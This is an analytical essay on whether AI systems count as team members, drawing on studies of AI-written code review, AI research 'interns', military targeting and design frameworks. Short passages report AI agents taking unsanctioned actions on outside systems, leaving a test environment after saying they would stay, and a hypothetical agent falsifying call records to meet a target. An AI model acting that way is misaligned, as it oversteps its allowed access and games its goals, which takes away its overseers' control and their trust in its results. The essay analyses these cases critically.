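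The increase in pull requests does not appear to come from engineers splitting their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Neither the number nor the size of pull requests shows how much the extra code was worth to customers. The extra code was also more expensive to produce. Spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, while output rose only about 1.7 times.

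The company as a whole was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Each reviewer's load therefore doubled, and the company gave much of the reviewing to AI as well.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

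The amount of code that no person reviewed grew more than the shares suggest, because the total was also growing. If the company started with 100 pull requests a month, 11 would have had no human review. At the later volume of 310, 99 would have had none, nine times as many. The number with a written human comment would also have risen, from 39 to about 65, but more slowly than the total.

These reviewers mostly approved what the AI had written, about half the time without a comment, whereas the analysts working through the bank's alert queue mostly dismiss the software's suggestions. Both jobs involve long periods of checking a machine, which would have worried Fitts's group.

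He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and an author was no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss a security flaw that nobody had found, or code that works but no one at the company understands. The company also paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects, where the gains were largest, so most companies should expect smaller gains.

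In this case, output rose but coordination got worse. The target was the number of finished pull requests, which reflected the gain but not the strain on reviewers. The ambulance service would have the same problem if it judged its software by the number of crews sent without checking how many of those decisions a dispatcher had looked at.

### Review in open projects

Two studies of public code on GitHub, a code-sharing website, suggest that the problem extends beyond one company, though the details vary. *On Autopilot* (2026) calls its subject "human-AI teaming" and compares pull requests, or proposed code changes, made by people alone, by AI alone, and by people using AI. It found that most pull requests by people using AI were closed without an explicit review.

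Contributors with little ownership of a project's code had their AI-assisted changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, although newcomers are usually expected to need more checking. The study suggests a benign reason, that people may be using AI mainly for easy fixes. "Teaming" here means only that a person and an AI both contributed to a change, not that they coordinated well or that anyone else on the project took part.

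*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. By the end of the period studied, 17 per cent of pull requests carried traceable signs of AI use. A person other than the author reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests without such signs, roughly the same share as in early 2024. For pull requests with signs of AI use, the share was typically 8.1 percentage points lower.

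That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that much of it came from a small number of very active people rather than from contributors in general becoming careless about AI-written code. Among contributors the study classes as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before the study could detect any AI use, to below 30 per cent. Their review rate was therefore already lower than other contributors' before the fall.

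Public code is only part of what an AI company writes, and its private projects may have stricter rules. Some changes that show no signs of AI may also have involved it. If so, the group without signs of AI includes some AI-assisted changes, which would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it is.

### "Intern" and "leads"

AI companies also use job titles for the systems that help with their own research. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and, in OpenAI's words, "still set our research priorities".

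OpenAI's system, like most interns, needed a good deal of help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours, so "successful" often means that a person and the system completed the task together. A manager planning staff numbers would want to know how long each intervention took, since correcting a misunderstanding might take ten minutes and finding a subtle error half a day.

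In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic described its Claude models in more senior terms, reporting that they had "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Humans also supervised this work. Anthropic acknowledged in the post that it had used its own models to rate how much of each piece of work Claude had led.

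Both companies were describing systems that worked under people's direction or supervision, although an intern ranks far below a leader in an office. The titles are therefore a poor guide to which system could do more. Claude can do most of the work on a project that people have chosen and can stop, so Anthropic's "leads" doesn't necessarily mean that the machine directs the humans, as in the arrangement called a minotaur in chess. The 26 per cent doesn't measure who has the power to choose or stop a project.

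Neither company's announcement reports a trial like the Procter & Gamble experiment. Both companies measured their own systems, and both benefit if investors and customers believe AI is speeding up their research. If Anthropic rated both months in the same way, the change there is too large for a modest error in the ratings to explain. But Claude's share could have risen because the models improved, because staff gave them a larger role, or because the company took on more work that the models do well. To separate these causes, Anthropic could give similar projects to researchers with and without Claude, and ask outside experts to judge the results without knowing which researchers had used it.

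## Does the term overstate machine agency?

Critics of human-machine teaming argue that people expect anyone they call a team member to have at least agreed to do a job and to be able to lose it by doing it badly. An office intern meets this standard, but the critics argue that no present machine can.

1. The members of a team share its goals, make commitments to each other and answer for their part of the work.
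2. Present machines do none of these things.
3. Anyone who calls a machine a team member therefore misdescribes the work.
4. People who accept the description will credit or blame the machine for things that other people decided, so the term also misplaces responsibility.

Defenders of teaming can reply that the critics set too high a standard for team membership, or that they underestimate what machines already do. The claim about responsibility is also a prediction about how people will behave, so it needs separate evidence. An ambulance dispatcher could call the ranking software "the new guy" and still know that her managers chose its priorities.

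### King on tools and deference

King objects that talk of teaming treats software as the equal of people, when he sees it as only a tool. Jacobin quotes him as saying that armed forces will use such tools "primarily to improve military understanding and intelligence".

King's own definition of AI leaves room for weak agency, though. According to the seminar notes on *AI, Automation, and War*, he defines AI as programs that handle data independently enough to produce useful results that nobody programmed. The dispatcher's wall map does not do this. His objection is therefore strongest against the idea that software has strong agency, with commitments of its own.

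King also argues that when commanders defer to AI, "that is a collective human choice". Amer Alnajar, who reviewed King's book, thinks this is a real insight but replies that choosing to defer is different from exercising meaningful oversight. He cites the book's figures for Lavender, 428 targets a day with 20 seconds to confirm each one.

Later reporting has cast doubt on the 20-second figure, but King's and Alnajar's claims are compatible whether or not it is accurate. As King says, a commander who allows too little time for checking has made a choice, and that choice covers the whole list. The commander is responsible for it, even though the officer's approval would be worth little, as Alnajar argues.

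Simona Soare, a panellist at the book's launch, questioned whether AI would remain a tool in King's sense. According to the University of Exeter, she drew on experiments and simulations with armed forces to suggest that AI might soon filter data in a way that frames or even determines what a commander thinks. King compares AI in planning to a new form of military cartography. Mapmakers also decide what a commander sees, but what a printed map shows doesn't change while the commander is reading it. If Soare is right, the word "tool" understates the software's influence. But influence alone doesn't make something a team member, since a newspaper can also shape a commander's thinking.

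### Conditions for membership

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass set out a stricter test in *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007). They argued that robots could not serve as teammates, mainly because robots lack good mental models (working pictures of the task and of the other people) and have little self-awareness. McCarthy (2024), in *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities*, lists what they required of a teammate:

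- sharing mental models with the others
- sharing a common goal
- putting the group's needs before its own
- seeing interdependence as a good thing
- knowing its role and fulfilling it
- trusting the others and having their trust

An experimenter can check whether a machine fulfils its role, as the researchers did with the computer pilot in the drone trial. Other conditions concern attitudes and are harder to apply. Software with no needs of its own can't put the group's needs first, so it fails that condition even though it also lacks the selfishness the condition is meant to exclude. Some human teams would also fail conditions like these. The overworked sailors on USS *Freedom* were certainly a crew, but they may not have welcomed their dependence on each other.

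McCarthy also describes a lower standard that other researchers have proposed. It counts a system as an autonomous teammate if it uses AI or something similar to make decisions or act within a given domain, can respond to new problems, and can coordinate and cooperate. AlphaGo would meet every requirement except coordination, and many current AI agents would probably meet them all. But none of these requirements makes a machine accountable for what it does, so the critics would still say that a machine that met them lacked what matters most.

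Some defenders of the term compare AI to animals instead of to people. A rescue service may describe a search dog as part of the team, although nobody expects the dog to account for its actions. The example shows that people use "team" more loosely than critics assume in the first step of their argument. It is weaker evidence on whether the word misleads, because almost everyone knows roughly what a dog can and can't be relied on to do. Software that tells a caller "I'll make sure a crew reaches you" is much easier to misunderstand.

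McCarthy expects users to treat AI systems as teammates whatever their designers call them, because people readily attribute minds and intentions to software. He describes a questionnaire by Wynne and Lyons that measures how much like a teammate a system seems, using six qualities that include goodwill, richness of communication and the presence of a mind. A fluent chatbot could score well on all six without having obligations to anyone. If McCarthy is right, a company that stopped using the word "teammate" would no longer encourage the misunderstanding, but some users would still have it.

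### Whose goals the machine serves

Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, focus more on a machine's position at work than on its mental abilities. They think "collaboration" implies that the parties have similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action, moral agency or moral responsibility. In their view, current AI does not meet this condition, and pretending otherwise would be socially harmful.

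Evans and colleagues propose the term "heteronomy", which means being under someone else's rule. A machine may have much freedom in how it pursues an end, but at least one person has always chosen that end. That person's interests may differ from those of the people who work with the machine. Evans and colleagues therefore describe workplace AI as mainly an extension of capital, not of labour. Most people's AI "co-workers" will probably belong to their employer.

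Suppose the dispatcher is exhausted and making mistakes. If she tells the colleague at the next desk, he may cover for her until the end of the shift, but if she tells an AI assistant, her employer may own the record of the conversation. She needs to know whether she is confiding in a peer, not just whether the assistant is software. Evans and colleagues argue for separating real peers from false ones on grounds of this kind of transparency and respect for human dignity. Sarkar (2023) adds that "collaboration" takes credit away from the people whose labour lies behind AI, a complaint close to King's about AlphaGo.

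Human employees also work toward goals that somebody else chose, as the dispatcher does with the ambulance service's targets. But she and her colleague have interests outside the job, can side with each other against a manager, and can resign. The assistant's apparent loyalty depends on settings that the employer or supplier can change overnight.

The claim that people choose a machine's ends is also more complicated when several groups do the choosing. A developer may train a chatbot to decline certain requests, an employer may tell it to promote the company's products, and a user may ask it for neutral advice. The chatbot's answer is then a compromise that none of them fully chose. Each group still contributed an end, so heteronomy remains a fair description, but investigators would have to look at all three before deciding who was responsible for bad advice.

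### A member need not be an equal

Defenders of teaming reply that few human teams consist of equals. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) define their subject as people and autonomous agents working interdependently towards a common goal, where each is recognised as a team member with a distinct role. This definition doesn't require members to have equal authority. But it makes membership depend partly on recognition, and critics argue that people shouldn't recognise software as a team member.

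The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, took a similar position in a 2021 report on human-AI teaming. According to Xu and Gao's summary in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming* (2024), the Academies argued that treating people and AI as teammates lets researchers study how interaction within a team produces better results than individuals achieve separately. They said that treating them this way doesn't imply that the members are equivalent in agency, capability, responsibility or authority, and that people should be in charge for ethical and practical reasons.

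The committee also weakened the demand that team members share goals. According to *Human-AI Teaming*, a review of the report, the committee held that a team needs shared mental models, which suggest aligned goals, but remarked that "the true meaning of goal alignment is unclear". One reason is that goals exist at different levels. In the same operation, soldiers may be trying to hold a position while pilots are trying to destroy something. If people can belong to one team while pursuing different immediate goals, critics can't exclude a machine merely because its goal is narrower than the others'.

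Xu and Gao accept more of the objection than their terminology suggests. They write that current AI systems are "far from meeting the criteria for effective teammates", and they want people to lead with ultimate authority. They defend the term as a standard for designers to work towards. This use is reasonable in a laboratory, but an army buying software needs to know what it can do now, and calling it a teammate implies that it already meets the standard.

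The reply about inequality answers King's complaint about equal footing, since a ship's captain and her newest sailor belong to the same crew despite having very different authority. The reply doesn't answer the complaint about responsibility, because members of a human team all have some share of accountability, however unequal, and software has none. The newest sailor can face a disciplinary hearing for sleeping on watch. If the ship's software fails on watch, the hearing will be about the people who installed it, maintained it or relied on it.

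Xu and Gao's proposals for self-driving cars show how easily sharing tasks can be confused with sharing blame. They want drivers and vehicles to work as partners with "shared responsibilities", which would free drivers from the unsustainable job of supervising automation. If "responsibilities" means tasks, this is ordinary engineering, with the car keeping its lane while the driver watches a cyclist. But if the car hits the cyclist, it can't take a share of the blame. A driver who has heard that she shares responsibility might wrongly think she has less to answer for. Critics fear this confusion, although Xu and Gao don't say that drivers have less to answer for, and their insistence on human authority implies the opposite.

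### Teaming as the management of interdependence

Johnson and Vera avoid much of this argument because their case for teaming concerns the work rather than the machine's status. In their example, two musicians can play the same sheet of music as a solo or a duet, but a duet gives each player the extra job of coordinating with the other. To do that, they need to know where they depend on each other and have ways to signal and respond. The same requirements apply whenever a machine's work and a person's work affect each other.

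Their definition of interdependence covers all the relationships that people and machines use to manage their dependencies, not only cases where each party lacks something the other has. Each relationship has to work on both the machine's side and the person's. For example, the ambulance software's ability to warn that its travel times are doubtful is useless if the dispatcher's screen has nowhere to show the warning.

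In *Coactive Design*, Johnson uses "robot", "AI" and "agent" almost interchangeably because he thinks the need for teaming is the same in each case. *The Case for Teamwork* (2019), a letter replying to Johnson and Vera in *AI Magazine*, welcomed their article but pointed out that researchers had been making the case for teaming for three decades, with theories, computer models and experiments.

Such models can include something that resembles commitment. A programmer could program the ambulance software to warn the dispatcher before it stops tracking a crew. The software would then behave as Klein and colleagues' Basic Compact requires in that one respect, and the dispatcher could plan on getting the warning. But if the warning failed, the software would have malfunctioned, whereas a colleague who forgot to warn her would owe her an apology. The behaviour may be all that matters when designing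 a reliable control room, but this difference is important at an inquest.

Johnson and Vera give a good reason to study teamwork when designing machines, but it holds equally well if the machine isn't called a team "member". They recall that the astronauts planning the Apollo missions thought NASA was designing a flying machine for a human pilot, while the engineers thought it was designing an autonomous rocket that happened to carry passengers. Whichever description was right, probably neither the people nor the technology would have reached the Moon alone.

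Some writers on ethics also focus on how people and machines work together rather than on the machine itself. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* argues that two actions can each be right on their own and still produce a wrong result together. For instance, the dispatcher might send a spare crew to a fire just as the software sends the same crew to a stroke patient, because neither has checked what the other is doing. The article recommends judging the design of the collaboration, including how well each party monitors the other. *What ethical AI and robots could mean* similarly argues that what matters is how people set up and govern their relations with AI, not whether machines have human capacities.

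These arguments show that investigators can miss a failure if they examine each party's actions separately, but they don't show that the machine is partly responsible for it. Someone decided to let two parties assign the same crew without a check, and that person, or their employer, is the one who can be asked to explain.

### The cases compared

The cases from chess, Go, banking, war and offices differ greatly in how much the machine did. The table compares them on the points on which critics and defenders disagree. The Lavender entry is based on what Israeli officers told journalists, an account the army disputes.

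| Case | Who set the goal | Who could refuse | Who corrected errors | Who answered for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZackS in freestyle chess | The two players | The players, who rejected some engine moves | The players | The players |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | DeepMind | DeepMind, by declining the match | DeepMind's staff, with Fan Hui's help | DeepMind |
| Money-laundering alerts | Governments and bank managers | Analysts, for the alerts they saw | Analysts, engineers and validators | The bank and its officers |
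| Lavender | Commanders | Officers formally, but with little time or encouragement | Officers, one name at a time, if they noticed | Commanders, at least in principle |
| Maven at the XVIII Airborne Corps | Commanders | Operators and approving officers | Soldiers and engineers together | Commanders, though an engineer's part could be hard to trace |
| Advertising experiment | The researchers | The person, who alone could submit | The person or the AI agent, by editing | The person who submitted |
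| AI-written code at a software company | The chief technology officer | Human reviewers, for the code they reviewed | Developers, with human and AI reviewers | The company and its developers |

No machine in these cases set the overall goal or answered for the result, which supports the critics on strong agency. But the cases are few and deliberately chosen, so they can't show that no organisation has handed more over to machines.

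Machines were among those that corrected errors. The AI agent in the advertising experiment could rewrite a partner's text, and by the end of the software company study AI was reviewing most of the code. Checking a colleague's work is an ordinary part of teamwork, and a program can do it even if it cannot make promises. Critics therefore go too far if they say that machines take no part in what team members do.

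The power to refuse is harder to classify. The advertising agent could choose every ten seconds whether to act or wait, but it could not decline to take part. A chatbot that turns down a dangerous request does more than wait, and its user may find the refusal as final as a person's. But its developers normally trained it to refuse such requests, and they can train it to accept them. A person who refuses an order can keep refusing after her superiors change the rules.

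The Lavender case also shows that a person can be accountable for a decision without having much control over it. According to the officers, someone who approved a name had little practical opportunity to reject it, yet an inquiry could still ask him to explain the approval. He remains a team member by the critics' test, even though he may have influenced the decision less than the software did. A description that says only who counts as a member would leave out this difference in influence.

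### The agents of 2026

Current AI agents can complete much longer tasks than the systems in most of these cases. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures this with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, has a model attempt them, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-4, released in 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

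METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the newer figure is a lower limit. The hours refer to how long a task takes a person, and the model may work for much less time. A model also fails half the tasks at its horizon. A manager who gave it ten jobs of that length, similar to METR's, should expect about five failures and would need someone to identify them. METR's score doesn't measure whether the model warned anyone that it was about to fail, as a good teammate would.

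A horizon doesn't measure how often people have to step in during ordinary use, either. Johnson and Vera give such figures for self-driving cars in 2017. In the best company's cars, a safety driver prevented an accident about once every 50,000 miles, while human drivers had an injury accident about once every 1.5 million miles. The figures are old, and a prevented accident might not have injured anyone. But an employer would learn more about AI agents' independence from a similar count than from a job title.

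During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed that some of their agents, while under test, had taken unsanctioned actions on outside organisations' systems.

Both kinds of evidence support a high degree of weak agency. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2026) divides agency into seven capacities: representing the surroundings, pursuing goals, forming expectations about actions, choosing between actions, planning and checking progress, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. Each is a matter of degree. A sponge larva that swims towards light and a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room both have a little agency. An AI agent that finishes work that would take a person two days has far more, especially in planning.

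AI agents can plan more independently without choosing their own final goals. Chai and Railton write that people still set most of the goals of current agents, which are free to form smaller goals and plans along the way. Suppose the ambulance service tells an agent to reduce the average waiting time and lets it edit the call records. The agent could lower the average by marking the slowest calls as cancelled. Nobody wanted this, but it serves a goal that the managers set. Because unsanctioned actions can come about in this way, such an action isn't enough to show that a machine has a purpose of its own.

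The example complicates the idea that people choose a machine's ends. The managers wanted patients to get help sooner, but the agent optimized for the target they had set, which was a lower number. Evans and colleagues' account still identifies the people who chose the target, but choosing it did not give the managers control of the outcome.

Longer or less predictable work does not establish strong agency either. If an agent writes that it will stay inside a test environment and then leaves it, it has not broken its word in the way a contractor would have. A company that retrains the agent or shuts it down is repairing its product, and the company remains responsible for the damage, just as a bank remains responsible for the alerts its software closes.

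A defender could point out that an entity doesn't have to be human to answer for something. Chai and Railton note that an organised group can be an agent, and U.S. Bank's parent company paid for the failures in its monitoring. Perhaps a legislature could one day give an AI agent a similar legal status. But the bank's parent had money to lose and directors who could change its conduct. If a company had to put up the money for its AI agent's mistakes, the company would be paying, not the agent. A future machine might own property and care about losing it, which would be a reason to reconsider this argument, but longer time horizons alone would not.

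The term "team member" can therefore overstate a machine's commitment, by suggesting that it has accepted a shared goal and will answer for its part. It can at the same time understate the machine's independence, because people expect a colleague to stay within the understood limits of a job even if nobody has listed them all. King's word "tool" avoids the first mistake, but someone who takes it literally may make a larger mistake about independence, since tools don't look for a way round their instructions.

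A manager can make the mistake of thinking of the ambulance agent as a colleague or as a tool, and each mistake creates a different danger. A manager who thinks of it as a colleague may give it the same access to call records as a dispatcher. That access is reasonable for a dispatcher partly because she knows she could lose her job for falsifying a record, but the agent faces no such penalty. A manager who thinks of it as a tool may assume it needs no more supervision than a wall map and leave it running overnight with nobody watching.

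## Other ways to describe people working with AI

Critics and defenders of teaming have proposed several other descriptions of how people work with AI. King's term "military-tech teaming" refers to the people around the software, while other writers say more about how a person and a machine relate.

Two invented mistakes make the proposals easier to compare. In the first, a bank analyst spends 20 minutes on the alert about the florist's cash deposits, attributes them to Valentine's Day and overrules the software by closing the alert. This is a mistake, because the florist was laundering money. In the second, software like Lavender ranks a man as a likely militant, and an officer wrongly accepts the ranking and approves a strike on the man's home. He turns out to have been a civil defence worker.

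### Supertools

Ben Shneiderman, an American computer scientist, wants designers to think of AI systems as "supertools", machines that may do very complicated work but that people control and take responsibility for. According to McCarthy, Shneiderman avoids the word "teammate" because he thinks it plays down people's responsibility and creativity, and encourages designers to copy human abilities instead of using what computers do best.

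In his approach, users preview what the machine proposes, choose an action and start it, then manage the machine while it works. He also thinks adding automation doesn't have to reduce human control, so he measures the two on separate scales. The table applies his scales to a bank.

| | Little human control | Much human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little automation** | A fixed rule blocks large cash deposits, and the analyst can't lift the block | The analyst searches the florist's records by hand |
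| **Much automation** | An AI agent investigates alerts and closes them by itself | Software gathers the records and drafts a case file, and the analyst decides what to do with it |

Shneiderman usually wants a lot of both, as in the bottom right of the table. In the florist's case, a designer who followed him would start with the analyst's screen. The analyst might have passed the case on if the software had shown her that the shop was shut for repairs that week. The officer would need to be able to inspect the evidence behind the man's score and stop the strike, so a list of names with an "approve" button would be a poor supertool.

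But a better screen would not help an officer whose commander had told him to accept the list. A designer who thinks only about the user and the tool can easily miss an order like that. She may also take the ranking for granted, although somebody had to decide what counted as a sign of militancy.

The engineer Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, defended the term "teammate" in a 2022 exchange with Shneiderman. She had chaired the National Academies committee that defended the term while insisting that people and AI are not equals. According to McCarthy, critics of the tool view say its advocates confuse the claim that a machine can be a teammate of humans with the claim that it can match a human teammate. They also object that these advocates rely on examples such as digital cameras, satellite navigation and surgical robots, which involve much simpler work than "teammate"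 is supposed to describe.

The complaint about examples is more damaging. A photographer sees a bad picture at once and can take another, but the analyst may never find out about the florist, and the officer can't undo the strike. Shneiderman could reply that irreversible decisions need more human control, not a different word. That is a good answer where people can judge what they preview, but a weaker one where the machine's output rests on more data than anyone could check in the time available.

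### Joint cognitive systems

In the early 1980s Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who studied how people run complex machinery, proposed treating the people and machines doing a job as one unit, a "joint cognitive system". Woods later worked on the ten challenges for making automation a team player. According to McCarthy, Woods defined a cognitive system in 1985 as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan, monitor and change its actions. A person meets this definition, and an AI system can too. Researchers who take this approach measure how well the whole unit does the job, without having to settle whether the machine is a tool or a colleague.

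Hollnagel and Woods set the boundaries of the unit according to the purpose of the study. An investigator who included only the analyst and her software would ask why the two together missed the florist. One who included the managers could also ask why analysts have 20 minutes per alert. This choice can change the investigator's conclusion. At U.S. Bank, the main fault was the managers' cap on the number of alerts. Anyone who tested only how analysts handled the alerts they received could have missed it.

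This approach leads to testing people and machines together. Michael Rayo, Dane Morey and their colleagues have developed "joint activity testing", which measures how well the combination performs overall, how badly it fails when conditions change (brittleness) and how far it can adapt to something new (extensibility).

A bank could use the idea by planting invented laundering cases of increasing difficulty among its real payments, including some that the software is likely to score too low. It could then count the planted cases that both the software and the analysts missed, which it can't do for real laundering. An army could run a similar exercise with a list of proposed targets that included people it had confirmed to be civilians. If officers approved most of these people after 20 seconds but few after 20 minutes, commanders would know that the shorter review missed civilians whom a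 longer one would catch.

Woods expected people and machines with partly overlapping expertise to do better together than either could alone. McCarthy says few studies have measured this, but he describes one from 2019 in which chemists and a machine-learning system tried to identify compounds with certain properties. The chemists were right about 66 per cent of the time and the machine about 72 per cent. When the chemists' intuition guided which data the machine gathered, accuracy rose to about 76 per cent. This is complementarity, though the gain over the machine alone was only about four percentage points. The chemists directed the machine's search, much as the winners of the 2005 chess tournament chose which lines their engines examined.

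The main drawback of treating the officer, the software and the commander as one joint cognitive system is that investigators may learn exactly how it came to kill a civil defence worker without deciding who should answer for the death. A court can't try the system itself. A defender could reply that the method is for explaining failures and that a court can use the explanation, but this works only if the investigators record who set each part of the process as well as how the whole performed. Good average performance across the system could also hide one officer who approves every name.

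The approach doesn't settle the dispute over "teammate" either. McCarthy adopts its testing methods but still finds the teammate metaphor compelling as a guide to design, because people have long experience of working in teams.

### Centaurs and minotaurs

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, describes "centaur warfighting", which places more emphasis on who leads. He thinks that teams of people and machines will usually fight better than either alone. In his account, machines contribute speed, precision and the ability to combine large amounts of data, while people handle unexpected situations, make moral judgements, and remain in charge and therefore responsible.

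One of Scharre's models is an American gun system, in use since 2010, that shoots down incoming rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Radar and a computer control the gun, which can find and destroy targets without supervision. Military doctrine still requires a person to authorise each engagement, to reduce the risk of hitting friendly forces. Scharre accepts that combat may sometimes become too fast for people to do more than supervise such a system and step in.

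In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke (2023) expect machines to direct people more often than people direct machines.

1. AI is already better at the mental work that war needs most, such as tracking enemy forces and ranking targets, than robots are at the physical work. Robots struggle with mud and forests, and people still have to clear buildings and load weapons.
2. AI is also improving faster than robotics.
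3. Armies will therefore find it easier to replace the people who give directions than the people who carry them out.
4. As combat speeds up, forces that let machines decide will tend to win and to lose fewer of their own soldiers, so other forces will have to copy them.

Sparrow and Henschke think that other writers have missed this because the best-known military robots are aircraft, which meet few obstacles and don't have to handle objects. They find better examples in civilian work on the ground. Amazon's warehouses use an algorithm to decide where to store goods so that collecting them takes less time, and as a result workers couldn't find anything without devices that direct them. Logistics software likewise assigns routes to lorry drivers and monitors how they drive.

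Soldiers could reach the same position gradually. Suppose an infantryman wears a headset that marks threats, using data from drones and other soldiers' cameras. The army may call it an assistant, but it has information he lacks, and he puts his comrades at risk if he ignores it. Sparrow and Henschke think its advice will eventually have the force of orders. They suspect the gun system Scharre admires is already a minotaur, because its operators are unlikely to contradict it.

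Scharre doubts that machines can make the judgements about context that the laws of war require. Sparrow and Henschke answer that the context sometimes makes these judgements easy, because every enemy submarine, tank or fighter aircraft in a given area may be a legitimate target, and existing AI can tell these from civilian objects. This is a fair reply for submarines, but it doesn't cover the case of the officer, who had to distinguish a militant from a civil defence worker with similar phone habits. No rule about the area could have helped him tell them apart.

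Their forecast also assumes that AI will keep its advantage when an enemy is trying to fool it. An army led by a program like KataGo might win most battles and then lose very badly to an enemy who had found a weakness like the ring trap.

Someone deciding whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur would ask how free the officer was to refuse. The bank case is mixed. The analyst led when she overruled the software, but the software had selected which customers she would examine that day, much as the warehouse system determines where workers walk. Knowing who led does little to explain her mistake, since she was in charge of the decision and still got it wrong.

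Whether a team is a centaur or a minotaur also depends on where the observer draws its boundary, as Sparrow and Henschke admit. An AI squad leader might command soldiers while a human officer commands the AI. They call the contrast between centaurs and minotaurs "undoubtedly overdrawn", but keep it as a reminder that people will not always be in charge. Even an "autonomous" weapon depends on the hidden labour of people who load, repair and maintain it, and Sparrow and Henschke count these people as the minotaur's body.

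They expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible for a machine's orders. They are still uneasy about the orders, because sending people to their deaths on a machine's decision seems to treat those people as mere means. But human commanders also send soldiers to die for larger purposes, and a minotaur might bring more soldiers home.

In their view, an army that refused to put soldiers under machines would need robots that can work for long periods in rough conditions, and a clearer account of what is wrong with machine command. It might also want an international ban. If it used autonomous weapons, it would find it hard to explain why machines may kill people but not command them.

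### Distributed agency

The political scientist Ingvild Bode thinks that military planners are too quick to assume a neat hierarchy, with people on top using machines for their own ends. In *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a 2025 brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, she describes agency as "distributed". She argues that it arises from the interaction between people and machines, so studying either alone is not enough to understand it. The machine takes part in the decision, but people have already shaped the machine through their choices about its design and training data.

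Bode places ways of working along a spectrum, from those that leave more room for human agency to those that leave more room for machine agency. Large amounts of data, short deadlines and automation bias all push decisions towards the machine end. Air defence operators, for example, may have only seconds to authorise a shot. A person who must approve such decisions can become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", absorbing the blame for a decision they hardly controlled as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

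Bode asks armed forces to identify where each of their practices falls on the spectrum and track how that changes. She then wants them to decide which practices are acceptable, write guidelines and train their staff accordingly. She suggests that leaving more to the machine may be less of a problem in processing data than in nominating targets.

On this approach, an investigation of the florist's case would start well before the analyst opened the alert. It would examine who chose the threshold, which facts the software displayed and how the analyst's earlier decisions had trained it. An investigation of the officer's case would similarly range from the people who labelled the training data to the commander who set the time for each review. The officer is a good example of a moral crumple zone, since he could lose his career over a choice that others had largely made for him.

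The spectrum has no unit of measurement, so two investigators could agree on everything that happened and still place the officer's approval at different points. Records of how often officers reject a recommendation after looking at the evidence could help make these placements more exact.

A more serious worry is that a commander might use the phrase "distributed agency" to shift some of the blame onto a machine. Bode rejects this because international law requires people who can be held responsible. Agency in the weak sense can be spread across people and machines while accountability stays with the people. That leaves the problem of dividing accountability among perhaps dozens of people, and a map of who influenced a decision doesn't show how much each person should answer for.

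People may also feel more responsible than their influence justifies. In *Conscientious Centaurs*, the US Navy chaplain Jonathan Alexander (2025) starts from the French sociologist Bruno Latour's example of a chimpanzee that knocks down a banana with a stick. Latour held that the chimpanzee and the stick reach the banana together, as a "collective". Alexander argues that soldiers could form similar collectives with autonomous weapons. They might then suffer moral injury, lasting damage to the conscience, when a weapon kills someone unlawfully. Other writers have predicted that such weapons would spare soldiers this harm or make them indifferent.

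Alexander's case is theoretical and includes no measurements of soldiers who have used such weapons. But if he is right, mental health services should not assume that the officer will be untroubled just because the software chose the name. The officer also approved the strike, which gives him more reason for guilt than the operator of a weapon that picks its own targets has.

### Humans as handlers

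*AI, Trust, and Teaming*, by the philosopher Wood (2026), uses the military dog as a model for AI. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, and the dog sometimes disobeys, but an experienced handler can often sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood thinks that people who work with opaque AI systems need the same familiarity with them, and that this matters more for trust than an explanation of how the system works. He criticises the centaur image because a centaur is a single creature, so the image makes the machine look like an extension of the person, when the machine may do things the person never intended.

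Wood argues that handlers are responsible for what their systems do, just as a dog's handler is responsible for deciding to remove its muzzle, and that in return they should be involved at every stage.

- During training, they learn what data the developers use and which mistakes the system makes, and they try to trick or "break" it.
- In the field, they judge whether it is lawful and safe to use the system, and halt a strike if it isn't.
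- After a mission, they help technicians to find faults and have a say in any retraining.

This would have helped the officer more than any other proposal. If the team training the software had counted civil defence workers as militants, as one of Abraham's sources said of Lavender, a handler who was present could have objected. At least he would have known which mistake to look for. The florist's analyst might have learned during training how often the software was right about shops that deal in cash, and so been slower to overrule it.

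Wood has medicine and war in mind rather than banking, and his proposal would suit only some banks. Amicelle found if-then rules in most monitoring programs, and analysts can read these rules, so they don't need to develop a feel for them. A bank that bought a machine-learning model from a supplier would have more use for handlers, but its analysts would seldom have been present when the supplier trained the model.

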